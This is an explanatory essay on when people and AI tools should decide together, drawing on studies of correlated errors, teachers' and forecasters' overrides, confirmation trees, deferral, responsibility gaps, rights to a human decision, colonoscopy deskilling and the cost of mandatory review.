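Suppose 100,000 people are tested for a rare disease that 100 of them have. A doctor flags 70 of the sick people but also 1% of the healthy ones, or 999 people. A program is exactly as accurate. A flag from either one alone means only a 6.5% chance of disease, because healthy people so outnumber sick ones that most flags are false alarms.

If the doctor examines the patient and the program analyses blood samples, their errors may be independent. In that case, the doctor and the program would both flag 49 sick people and about 10 healthy ones, so a patient flagged by both would have an 83% chance of being ill. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues use these figures in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) to show that two weak signals can together justify a treatment that neither would justify alone.

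Now suppose the program reads the same X-ray as the doctor, and so repeats half of the doctor's false alarms and 85% of the correct flags. Both flag about 60 sick people and 500 healthy ones, so a person flagged by both has only an 11% chance of disease. A doctor who treats the program's agreement as independent confirmation will still believe the chance is 83%, and will treat about eight healthy people for every sick one. This mistake is called correlation neglect, and Agarwal and colleagues found it among the radiologists in their chest X-ray experiment.

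### When the doctor is better off without the program

Amin and colleagues worked out how much evidence a person and an AI must share before correlation neglect outweighs the benefit of the AI's information. In their model, the person and the AI each estimate a number by averaging pieces of evidence of equal quality. The overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has.

Suppose the doctor and the program now estimate how advanced a patient's disease is. The doctor has 20 pieces of evidence, which include 80% of the program's evidence. The doctor combines their two averages, weighting each as if none of the evidence overlapped. The table shows the average squared error for three versions of the program, on a scale where the doctor alone scores 100 and lower is better.

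| Program's evidence | Doctor alone | Program alone | Doctor with program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pieces, 8 shared | 100 | 200 | 102 |
| 20 pieces, 16 shared | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| 25 pieces, 20 shared | 100 | 80 | 84 |

With the weakest program, the doctor seems to have 30 pieces of evidence but really has 22, because eight are counted twice. The double counting hurts slightly more than the two new pieces help, so the hospital should not show the doctor the program's estimate. The middle version adds enough new evidence that the doctor and the program together do better than either alone. The strongest version helps the doctor even more, but the hospital would do better still using the program's estimate alone.

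The model implies that seeing the program's estimate always helps a doctor who already has half or less of the program's evidence. If the doctor has 80% of it, the estimate helps only if the program has at least 60% as much evidence as the doctor. If the doctor has nearly all of it, the assisted doctor may never be the best choice. The hospital should then switch straight from the doctor alone to the program alone as the program improves.

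If each new version of a program draws more evidence from the same kinds of records, the proportion of its evidence that doctors already have stays roughly constant, even as the program improves. Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving while people keep using it in the same way, AI alone eventually becomes the most accurate option. But a doctor who allowed correctly for this overlap would never be worse off for seeing the program's estimate.

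The theorem assumes that errors follow a normal distribution, that the harm from an error rises with its square, and that the doctor knows how accurate each source is and overlooks only the overlap between them. Real doctors make other mistakes too. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study gave the AI too little weight, which would partly offset the double counting. The exact thresholds are therefore unreliable, but a hospital can estimate the overlap by comparing its doctors' errors with the program's on past cases.

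### What other theorems assume

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) study yes-or-no decisions without assuming normal distributions. They show that complementarity depends on whether the person and the AI can correct each other's errors. In their baseline case, they assume that the two judge independently and that each is right more than half the time for both sick and healthy patients.

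If an answer stands whenever the doctor and the program agree on it, only their disagreements affect whether the pair is more accurate than either one alone. The pair is more accurate than the program if more than half of its decisions to override the program are right, as in the mole example. To be more accurate than the doctor as well, the program must be right more often than the doctor in the disagreements where the pair chooses the program's answer.

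The averages from Berger and colleagues show that people can pass one of these tests and fail the other. People's overrides did slightly more harm than good, so people with AI did worse than the AI alone. But in every 100 cases, they switched to the AI's answer about 7 times when only the AI was right and 3 times when only they were right, so they did better than people without AI. The pooled experiments had the same two results on average.

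Campagner and colleagues also looked at seven clinical cases and described a "dominance trap", in which an AI's large advantage over people makes them less likely to correct it. This is a problem because a strong AI can still make errors that a doctor would have caught.

The number of disagreements depends on how closely the errors are correlated. Suppose a doctor and a program are each right 80% of the time. They disagree in 32% of cases if their errors are independent, but in only 16% if the correlation is 0.5. If they settle on the right answer in 70% of disagreements, their combined accuracy is 86.4% when the errors are independent and 83.2% when the correlation is 0.5.

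Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that above a certain correlation between the person and the AI, no rule based only on their answers and confidence can beat the better of the two. They reason that the remaining disagreements are mostly cases where both are unsure, so confidence no longer shows who is right.

The paper's simple formula puts the correlation limit at roughly the parties' accuracy, but it assumes normally distributed evidence and two similar parties who are only slightly better than guessing. The paper also applies it to parties who are 80% accurate, where it fails. The fuller version of the formula gives a limit of 3.2 there, which no correlation can reach because the maximum is 1. Still, the paper's predictions closely tracked the accuracy of human–AI pairs in tests on sorting photographs. A hospital can conclude that shared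 errors reduce the possible gain, but it should not use the formula to rule out a doctor's check. The result also doesn't apply to people who discuss a case and reach an answer that neither had at first.

Doctors often do not know how accurate a new AI program is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study when a person in that position can be sure of benefiting from the program. They assume that errors are normally distributed, and that the person can compare her own predictions with the AI's but knows only a minimum for how closely the AI's predictions track the truth. If her errors and the AI's are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, she can guarantee an improvement by moving her estimate a little towards the new information in the AI's.

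If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee holds only if

shared error < minimum link between the AI's prediction and the truth × share of the variation in her predictions that is error

Shared error and the link to the truth are both covariances, which measure how much two quantities vary together. An excellent doctor has little error of her own, so even a small amount of shared error can remove the guarantee that she will benefit from the program, though she still might. This is a practical problem because Byun and Wilder found that people and language models made positively correlated errors in data on forecasting and social science. Asking the models to look for factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably eliminate it.

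### Why people leave errors in place

People leave errors uncorrected even when the evidence is plain, although the theories treat a person's mistakes as errors in weighing evidence. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers one piece of schoolwork each, with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were right. Some teachers saw work with four right answers, which deserved an 8, and the others saw work with only one, which deserved a 2, so the proposed mark was either too harsh or too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the proposed mark came from a colleague or from an AI system, then asked for the teacher's own mark.

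When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers ended up about 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given it and 1.6 if they thought an AI had. After statistical adjustment, the AI label put them 0.30 points, or 22%, further from the fair mark (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50 points). When the proposed mark was too lenient, teachers ended up 1.9 points away with the colleague label and 1.8 with the AI label, which is not a clear difference.

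The proposed mark influenced teachers more than the label saying who had given it. Whatever the label, teachers on average corrected only part of a three-point error that they could find by counting. Some may have had their own reasons for a different mark, but an organisation that shows reviewers a proposed answer should expect their judgments to shift towards it, even if the reviewers don't especially trust AI.

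Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence in the AI. The evidence for this is weak. They asked about competence only after the teachers had chosen their marks, and the teachers rated the human grader's ability higher than the AI's in both situations, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation. The effect of the AI label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, held a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, but the differences between groups were uncertain. The experiment used one easy exercise per teacher, in one country, so it can't show how teachers mark a whole class's essays.

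A lack of information causes a different problem. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American teenagers had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each teenager, such as favourite subject and family socio-economic status. They chose to get a forecast from either a statistical model or another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. Some had to accept the forecast, while others could change it.

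Letting people change the model's forecast made them more willing to use the model (they chose it 73% of the time instead of 66%), but it also raised the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. People were less likely to adjust forecasts that were wrong by at least 26 percentiles than better ones (60% compared with 64%), and they changed the bad forecasts by less (9.6 percentiles on average, compared with 11.3).

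These people had the same nine facts as the model and no feedback, so they could hardly tell which forecasts were badly wrong. Experts with extra information might have done better. The small loss of accuracy could also be worth accepting if it persuades people to use a model they would otherwise ignore. With the same change in uptake, the overall average error would fall if people who refused the model made average errors of more than about 24 percentiles on their own. This experiment showed no such benefit, because the alternative to the model was a human forecast of equal quality.

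The teachers had the evidence they needed but used only part of it, so seeing the information in a different order might help them. The forecasters had nothing to check the model against and would need new information or a rule against adjusting its output.

### Warnings and explanations

The easiest remedy is to tell people that the AI makes mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who received such a warning said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of those who received no warning. The two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI erred, 24.4% and 20.5%. People can also notice that some answers are wrong without correcting the ones that need it.

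Rigissa Megalokonomou, who worked on the marking experiment, says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people also need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to go wrong. Her team is developing training on this for teachers but has not yet reported results. Explanations and confidence scores are more common remedies, but neither made a significant difference on average in the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues pooled.

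### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Some systems never prompt people for their own judgement. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Staff see its assessment and press one button to confirm it or another to change it, and they agree with it 96.8% of the time.

Asking staff to write down their own assessment before they see the AI's would at least show how often they disagree with it. This may not improve the final decision, because people tend to defend an answer they have already given. In one of the chatbot trials, doctors who wrote their diagnoses before reading the AI's did no better than those who read the AI's first.

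The confirmation tree avoids this by sending disagreements to a second person who has not seen the AI's answer. When Berger and colleagues simulated it with existing judgements, it was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than advice, and the gains across the ten datasets ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 points. The gain was 8 points when the first person was in the weakest third of judges and 1.9 points when they were in the best third.

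The main drawback is the second person's time. The first person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases, so 1,000 decisions would need about 330 extra judgements and produce about 45 more correct answers, or about one for every seven judgements. An organisation could get more correct answers by giving these cases to its best experts. Berger and colleagues found that a high-performing tiebreaker raised accuracy by 5.6 to 17 percentage points over advice, depending on the first person's skill.

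The method works badly when people are near chance. In three tests with fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51.1% of the time, advice with an explanation did better than the tree. The tree was also about 12 points less accurate than advice on the cases the AI got wrong, though about 10 points more accurate on the much larger number it got right. If a wrong AI answer could kill a patient and a wrong human override would only lead to an extra test, the hospital might reasonably prefer advice, even though it is less accurate overall. Nobody has yet compared the two methods in a live trial here, so the gain in practice could be smaller.

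### Letting the AI pass on the cases it finds hard

Deferral is a form of triage in which the AI usually passes on cases without showing its own answer. The simplest version passes on any case where the AI's confidence falls below a threshold. Learning to defer goes further by training the system on people's past decisions as well as the right answers, so that it can estimate who is more likely to be right. It should pass on a case if

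person's chance of being right − cost of the person's time > AI's chance of being right

with the cost expressed on the same scale as accuracy. Suppose 80% of a clinic's scans are ordinary and 20% are unusual:

| | AI | Doctor | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary scans | 98% | 93% | AI |
| Accuracy on unusual scans | 70% | 85% | Doctor |
| Accuracy on all scans | 92.4% | 91.4% | 95.4% if each takes the scans they read best |

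The doctor reads only a fifth of the scans, and the result is better than either the doctor or the AI could achieve alone. A confidence threshold might miss some of this gain, because the AI could be unsure about a scan that doctors also find difficult. Passing that scan to a doctor takes time without improving accuracy.

This remedy fits the evidence from radiology, where Agarwal and colleagues concluded that most cases should go either to the AI or to an unaided radiologist. But there is little direct evidence of its effect. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. In those three, people and AI together did better on average than either alone (*g* = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

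Deferral also requires a way to tell when the AI is likely to be wrong. Margondai and colleagues cite research in which language models' stated confidence was 80% to 100% whether or not they were right. A clinic using such a model would have to estimate its reliability from its record on similar cases, and repeat the work after each update. The clinic would also need enough past decisions by its own doctors to know where they do better than the model. Campagner and colleagues point out that finding the best deferral rule is computationally infeasible in general, so a clinic has to settle for an approximation.

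### Showing the AI's view only in selected cases

A hospital can also let the doctor decide every case but show the AI's prediction only where it is likely to help. The AI's uncertain predictions did harm in the chest X-ray experiment, so the hospital could hide those. The model of Amin and colleagues suggests another rule, hiding the AI's predictions on tasks where the AI is weak and relies mostly on evidence the doctor already has.

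The safety net in the German breast screening study raised alerts on only some scans, and about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. That is little extra work for each cancer found, but the study did not compare selective alerts with showing the program's view on every scan.

Hiding the AI's view can also mislead people. A doctor who knows that the program reports only confident results may take silence to mean that a scan is unclear, or that nothing is wrong. Before adopting the rule, a hospital would need to compare it with the doctor alone, the AI alone and ordinary advice, and check what doctors do when the program stays silent.

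## Arguments from responsibility, dignity and skill

A hospital could run that comparison, find that the program is most accurate on its own, and still want doctors to have the final say. Someone may have to answer for each decision, and patients may be entitled to a person's judgement. Doctors who stop making decisions may lose the skill, and a program that every clinic uses can repeat one mistake in all of them. None of these arguments requires doctors to be more accurate than the program, but each has to justify any extra errors and the time that a doctor's review takes.

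### The responsibility gap

People usually blame someone for a harm only if that person could have foreseen and prevented it. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines undermine this condition. Engineers write the rules of a conventional machine, so they can predict what it will do. A learning machine forms its own rules from data, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict its behaviour, and it would be unfair to hold either responsible. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

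Matthias was mainly concerned with blame, but philosophers have since described related gaps. Suppose the mole program clears a melanoma and the patient dies. Any of these people could be missing:

- someone who deserves blame for the missed cancer
- someone who can explain to the family why the program cleared the mole
- an official who can explain to the public how the health service makes such decisions
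- someone who sees it as their job to prevent the next such death

A doctor with the final say seems to fill all these roles, but only if she made up her own mind. If she just accepted the program's answer, she can tell the family little more than that the program is usually right.

Matthias also demands more foresight than responsibility normally requires. A drug company cannot predict which patients will react badly to a drug, but it can know roughly how many will, and it is still responsible for selling the drug. Similarly, a health service can learn from tests that a program misses 2% of melanomas. Much medical software also stops learning before it reaches a clinic, which makes its error rate easier to measure.

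A defender of the idea of a responsibility gap could reply that taking a known risk differs from causing a particular patient's death. That is true, but it is equally true of drugs, so it does not make the risk of AI unusual. Other critics reject the concept of a responsibility gap itself. *Responsibility assignment won't solve the moral issues of artificial intelligence* (2022) argues that talk of responsibility obscures how complex these situations are. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the concept with two narrower ones, about what people can know and who has control. Control matters more for the final say, because a hospital can put a doctor's name on a decision without giving her much control over it.

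### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person in that position, who has little control, can take the blame for an accident and so protect the reputation of the technology. The name refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. After an automatic shutdown, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the reactor core, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although the control room was badly designed and managers had ignored problems with the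 plant's filters.

The operators had the final say, but they lacked the information to use it well, and they made the accident worse by overriding the machine. A local journalist later said that the plant would have saved itself if they had not intervened.

Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the car's systems and take over in an emergency, faced possible criminal charges when Elish wrote. A reviewer who signs 300 AI recommendations a day would be in a similar position if one of them caused a death.

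This could be an argument for giving reviewers more control instead of removing them. A reviewer who has enough time and evidence can fairly be blamed for a careless decision. But the more the AI outperforms her, the less often she should override it, and the harder it becomes to blame her for letting one of its errors through.

### Making the organisation liable

The organisation that uses a program is often better placed to answer for it than the reviewer. It chose the program, sets the reviewer's workload, and can measure errors over thousands of cases. It can also pay compensation or buy insurance to cover it. If it had to compensate every patient the program harmed, even when nobody was careless, it would have a reason to keep doctors as reviewers only where they prevent costly errors.

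Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, instead propose closing the gap by sharing responsibility. In practice, each party may blame the others. A law could avoid this by making the organisation pay the patient first and letting it recover the money later from a negligent software company or clinician.

Liability is less effective against harms that nobody can prove, such as the needless jailing of a defendant who would have behaved well. It also does not give a grieving family an explanation or an apology. To provide these, a hospital could name a senior doctor who approves the program, accepts its measured error rate, and must explain its failures in public. Unlike a hurried reviewer, this doctor would control whether and how the hospital used the program.

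So making the organisation liable, with a named person in charge, could provide most of the responsibility that a human final say provides, and often do it better. It would not satisfy someone who thinks a person must weigh every serious decision individually. That view concerns how institutions should treat people, and it needs a separate defence.

### The claimed right to a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR is the best-known legal version of this claim, and American courts have moved in the same direction. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a risk score could not be the deciding factor in judging whether an offender could be supervised safely in the community.

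In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) examines four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy across the population, a person's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the need for reasoned and individual treatment by the state, and harm to third parties. He concludes that none of them justifies a general right.

Huq argues in part that the line between human and machine decisions is less clear than it looks. People choose a program's data, its goal and the score at which it refuses someone, so a person who demands a human decision is usually asking for human involvement at a later stage, by someone who has seen her case. Huq would replace the right to a human decision with one that courts could enforce, a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", to deal with concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination. In statistics, a risk score is well calibrated if, for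 example, about 20% of the people it rates at 20% risk go on to do what it predicts.

Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, goes further and concludes that the right has failed on every ground, from accuracy to dignity. He argues that a person in the loop is not enough, and would look for other legal ways to protect people's agency.

However, calibration does not fully answer the concern about dignity. A score can be right on average about people like the applicant but ignore what makes her case different. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which defenders of algorithms overlook when they point to human failings. A judge can take pity on a defendant or decide that applying a rule would be cruel. A more accurate forecast of rearrest would not supply that judgement.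 The argument is strongest for decisions that condemn someone, such as criminal sentences, and much weaker for those that only measure something, such as a speed camera's reading.

### Being heard, receiving reasons and having an appeal

People who ask for a human decision may want several things, most of which do not require a person to have the final say. Suppose a woman loses her unemployment benefit because a program decides that she left her job without good reason.

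| What she might want | What it means here | Does it need a human final say? |
|---|---|---|
| To be heard | She can explain that her employer stopped paying her | No, if the process takes her account into consideration |
| To receive reasons | She learns which fact counted against her | No, if the stated reason is the one that determined the result |
| To have an appeal | Someone can re-examine and reverse the decision | Only in the cases that people contest |
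| To have a person judge her | A person decides whether she keeps the benefit | Yes |

A human signature does not guarantee the other three either. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes Nevada's plan for an AI to read hearing transcripts and evidence in unemployment cases and recommend a ruling with its own analysis. A referee who agrees signs the decision, but one who disagrees has to revise it, and the department then investigates the discrepancy.

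A claimant in Nevada would therefore have a hearing and a decision with a person's name on it. But the referee might never have worked through the reasons given, and would find it easier to agree with them than to disagree. If the woman in the example most wants to know why she lost her benefit, this process could serve her worse than an openly automated one that accurately identified the deciding fact.

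Huq retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil that shows the value of an appeal. An automated background check in Arkansas wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, who was then denied federal housing assistance. The error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into the result. Taylor needed someone with the time and authority to correct a mistake, and a right to appeal would provide that without requiring a person to decide every application. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right of this kind, modelled on due process.

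Appeals do little for people who do not know that an error occurred. Human attention, when it is scarce, may also go to those with money or influence, which Levesque (2024) calls "analog privilege". Her examples include premium human legal services for the well-off and human review for a select few users of online platforms, while automated systems deal with everyone else. It is hard to defend human decisions on grounds of equal dignity if only some people can obtain them.

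### What affected people want

Shany (2023) finds that advocates have used broad political support, along with moral claims and an analysis of the problem, to justify new human rights. Public support for a right to a human decision is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited.

Huq cites a 2018 Accenture survey in which most patients preferred seeing a doctor in person to virtual care. Virtual care can mean a video call with a human doctor, so the result is weak evidence of how patients feel about AI. He also cites research by Binns and colleagues from the same year, in which some people thought it inherently unfair for an algorithm to make important decisions from past data. This finding is more relevant, but people who object in principle might still choose the algorithm if it were faster or more likely to be right.

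In the baseball league's 2024 survey, just over half of players and coaches preferred umpires making the calls, with appeals to the machine, over umpires alone or full automation. Calling strikes is very different from deciding benefit claims, but the result shows why a survey that offers only "human" or "machine" may miss what people would choose.

Following people's preference for human judgement can also lead to worse results. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a program that was very good at finding defective water pipes and, under community pressure, returned to human judgement. Residents may have had good reasons to distrust officials and their software, but human judgement had a far lower success rate.

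The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may eventually give way to calls for AI. Researchers would get better evidence by offering benefit claimants or patients a real choice between a human and an AI decision, telling them each option's error rate and waiting time, and asking again which they prefer once they know the result.

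### Ironies of automation

The argument from skill concerns what happens to the people who keep the final say. Bainbridge called it an irony that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then gives the operator the "impossible task" of checking that it is working. If a calculation is too fast or complex for a person to verify in real time, the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. He has no good standard for judging that either if the company automated the task because human judgement was inadequate.

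She argues that people lose physical skills they do not use, so a formerly experienced operator may perform like a beginner when he has to take over. He also finds it harder to recall knowledge he seldom needs. Because a takeover usually happens when something unusual has gone wrong, he needs more skill than average when he has least practice. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may therefore require the most operator training.

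Having people monitor the machine does not solve the problem. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay effective attention to a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Making operators keep a log did not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also reported a concern that the first operators of automated plants relied on skills they had learned in years of manual work, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

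One objection is that people often give up old skills, and few need to do long division now that calculators are cheap and reliable. Bainbridge's argument applies only where someone still has to check the machine or take over when it fails. If a second system could do both more reliably than a person, a hospital would have less reason to preserve the skill.

### Finding polyps without AI

Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Software can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination, and the doctor decides what to do about them. A common measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

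In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

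The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but deskilling is only one possible explanation. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures nearly doubled. Busier doctors may have examined each bowel more quickly, but the study had no data on how long they took. The extra patients may also have been less likely to have adenomas. The rates fell more at the two centres where they were initially highest, as expected if those initial rates were high partly by chance.

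The results with AI are another reason for caution, because something other than a loss of unaided skill may have lowered detection rates both with and without the software. Doctors who used it after its introduction found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with the original 28.4%, though that difference could be due to chance. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed, so the doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous growths.

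Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, which is easier than counting patients with adenomas because it needs no laboratory test.

| Share of patients in whom doctors found a growth | Poland, 19 experienced doctors | Norway, 6 experienced doctors | Norway, 7 less experienced doctors |
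|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |

AI clearly helped only the less experienced doctors, and neither group's unaided performance changed significantly after AI was removed. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the last phase, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary. The Norwegian study also cannot rule out a modest lasting loss, and three of the less experienced doctors each did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

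A Japanese hospital came closer to the Polish arrangement by installing AI in half of its examination rooms. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) analysed 4,712 patients over three years and found no decline in detection when doctors worked without AI. But doctors normally improve over three years, which could hide a loss caused by AI. Together, the three studies make deskilling a reasonable worry, but it is far from an established effect.

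Even if the Polish result is entirely due to deskilling, it does not support giving a person the final say, because the doctors in the study had it throughout. Bainbridge recommended regular practice, either through hands-on control for part of each shift or on a simulator. Clinics could provide similar practice by switching the software off for some examinations.

Practice without AI also has a drawback, because doctors may miss more adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, if a clinic did 100 of every 1,000 colonoscopies without AI, its doctors would miss adenomas in about 8 patients in whom they would have found one with AI. That figure may be too high, since Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some doctors in the trials had already lost unaided skill. For experienced doctors like those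 in Norway, who gained nothing measurable from AI, the number could be close to zero.

### When one system repeats the same mistake

A doctor with a bad habit harms only her own patients, but a program with the same flaw harms patients at every clinic that uses it. This difference can matter even if the program makes fewer mistakes than doctors do.

Suppose doctors each miss 10% of melanomas, their errors are independent, and a program misses 5%. Two doctors would both miss a patient's melanoma 1% of the time, but two clinics using the same program would still miss it 5% of the time, because the program would make the same mistake at both. Patients who visit only one clinic are better off with the program. Doctors would miss fewer melanomas overall than the program only if more than about 56% of patients got a second opinion.

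Variety is therefore most useful when people can try again and need only one good answer. A job applicant with an unusual career might be rejected by every employer that uses the same screening program, whereas different recruiters would give her several separate chances. A defendant in a bail case cannot ask for a second judge. If one judge releases 90 of every 100 people and another releases 80, the main effect of variety is that a defendant's release depends partly on which judge hears the case.

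If their errors were independent, a program and a doctor would both miss only 0.5% of melanomas, compared with 1% for two doctors. Real errors are less independent than this, since people and AI in Berger and colleagues' study tended to go wrong on the same cases. Reviewers who see the same recommendation are likely to become even more alike. To keep the benefit of variety, a clinic needs a doctor who judges the mole before seeing the program's answer, or a program that makes different mistakes from the doctor's.

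A sudden fault is a different danger. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when a single cause disables several safeguards at once. Elish applies the term to Three Mile Island, where valves left closed after a routine test two days earlier kept backup water from reaching the tank that needed it. A faulty software update could similarly affect every clinic overnight.

Doctors can notice such a fault by reviewing a sample of cases. Suppose the program assesses 1,000 moles a day, and doctors judge 50 of them, chosen at random, without seeing its answers. If an update makes the program wrong in 10% of cases, the sample will contain five errors on average, with about a 0.5% chance of containing none. Clinics would still need a way to stop the program and enough doctors to take over.

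### What mandatory review costs

Nevada expected its AI to cut the time for an unemployment ruling from three hours to five minutes, according to AUSPUBLAW. Those figures make it possible to estimate how much time a more careful review would take.

Suppose an office receives 1,000 cases a month and its referees have 400 hours for rulings. An AI drafts a ruling for each case, and 50 of the drafts are wrong. Reviewing every draft for 30 minutes would correct 30 of them, and reviewing every draft for five minutes would correct 10. For simplicity, assume that referees never introduce errors into correct drafts.

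| | Referee writes each ruling | 30-minute review of a draft | 5-minute review of a draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours needed for 1,000 cases | 3,000 | 500 | 83 |
| Cases the office can finish each month | 133 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Cases added to the backlog each month | 867 | 200 | 0 |
| Wrong drafts corrected per 1,000 cases | – | 30 | 10 |

For 1,000 cases, the longer review takes 417 more hours and corrects 20 more errors, or about 21 hours per extra correction. If a referee's time costs $50 an hour, each extra correction costs about $1,000, which could be well worth spending to keep someone from losing months of benefits.

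The delay may be harder to justify. After six months, the office would have a backlog of 1,200 cases, and a new claimant would wait about six weeks for a ruling. Many of those waiting would be entitled to the money and have no other income. The office could hire more referees, but a rule that requires careful review without paying for it makes claimants wait longer.

Reviewing only some cases carefully would avoid most of the delay. If 400 of the drafts deny benefits, the office could spend 30 minutes on each denial and five minutes on each of the 600 approvals. That takes 250 hours, which leaves 150 hours for people who contest their rulings. If denials and approvals are equally likely to be wrong, referees would correct 12 of the 20 mistaken denials but only 6 of the 30 mistaken approvals. Mistaken approvals can also hurt claimants, because the state may later demand the money back. The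 office should therefore check a random sample of approvals more carefully too.

Requiring human review does more harm where no reviewer is available. A family that leaves hospital at night may go home without translated instructions, and a patient in Utah without a doctor may run out of a drug. These harms are easy to overlook because a hospital may record every error in a machine's output but keep no record of people who never received a translation or prescription.
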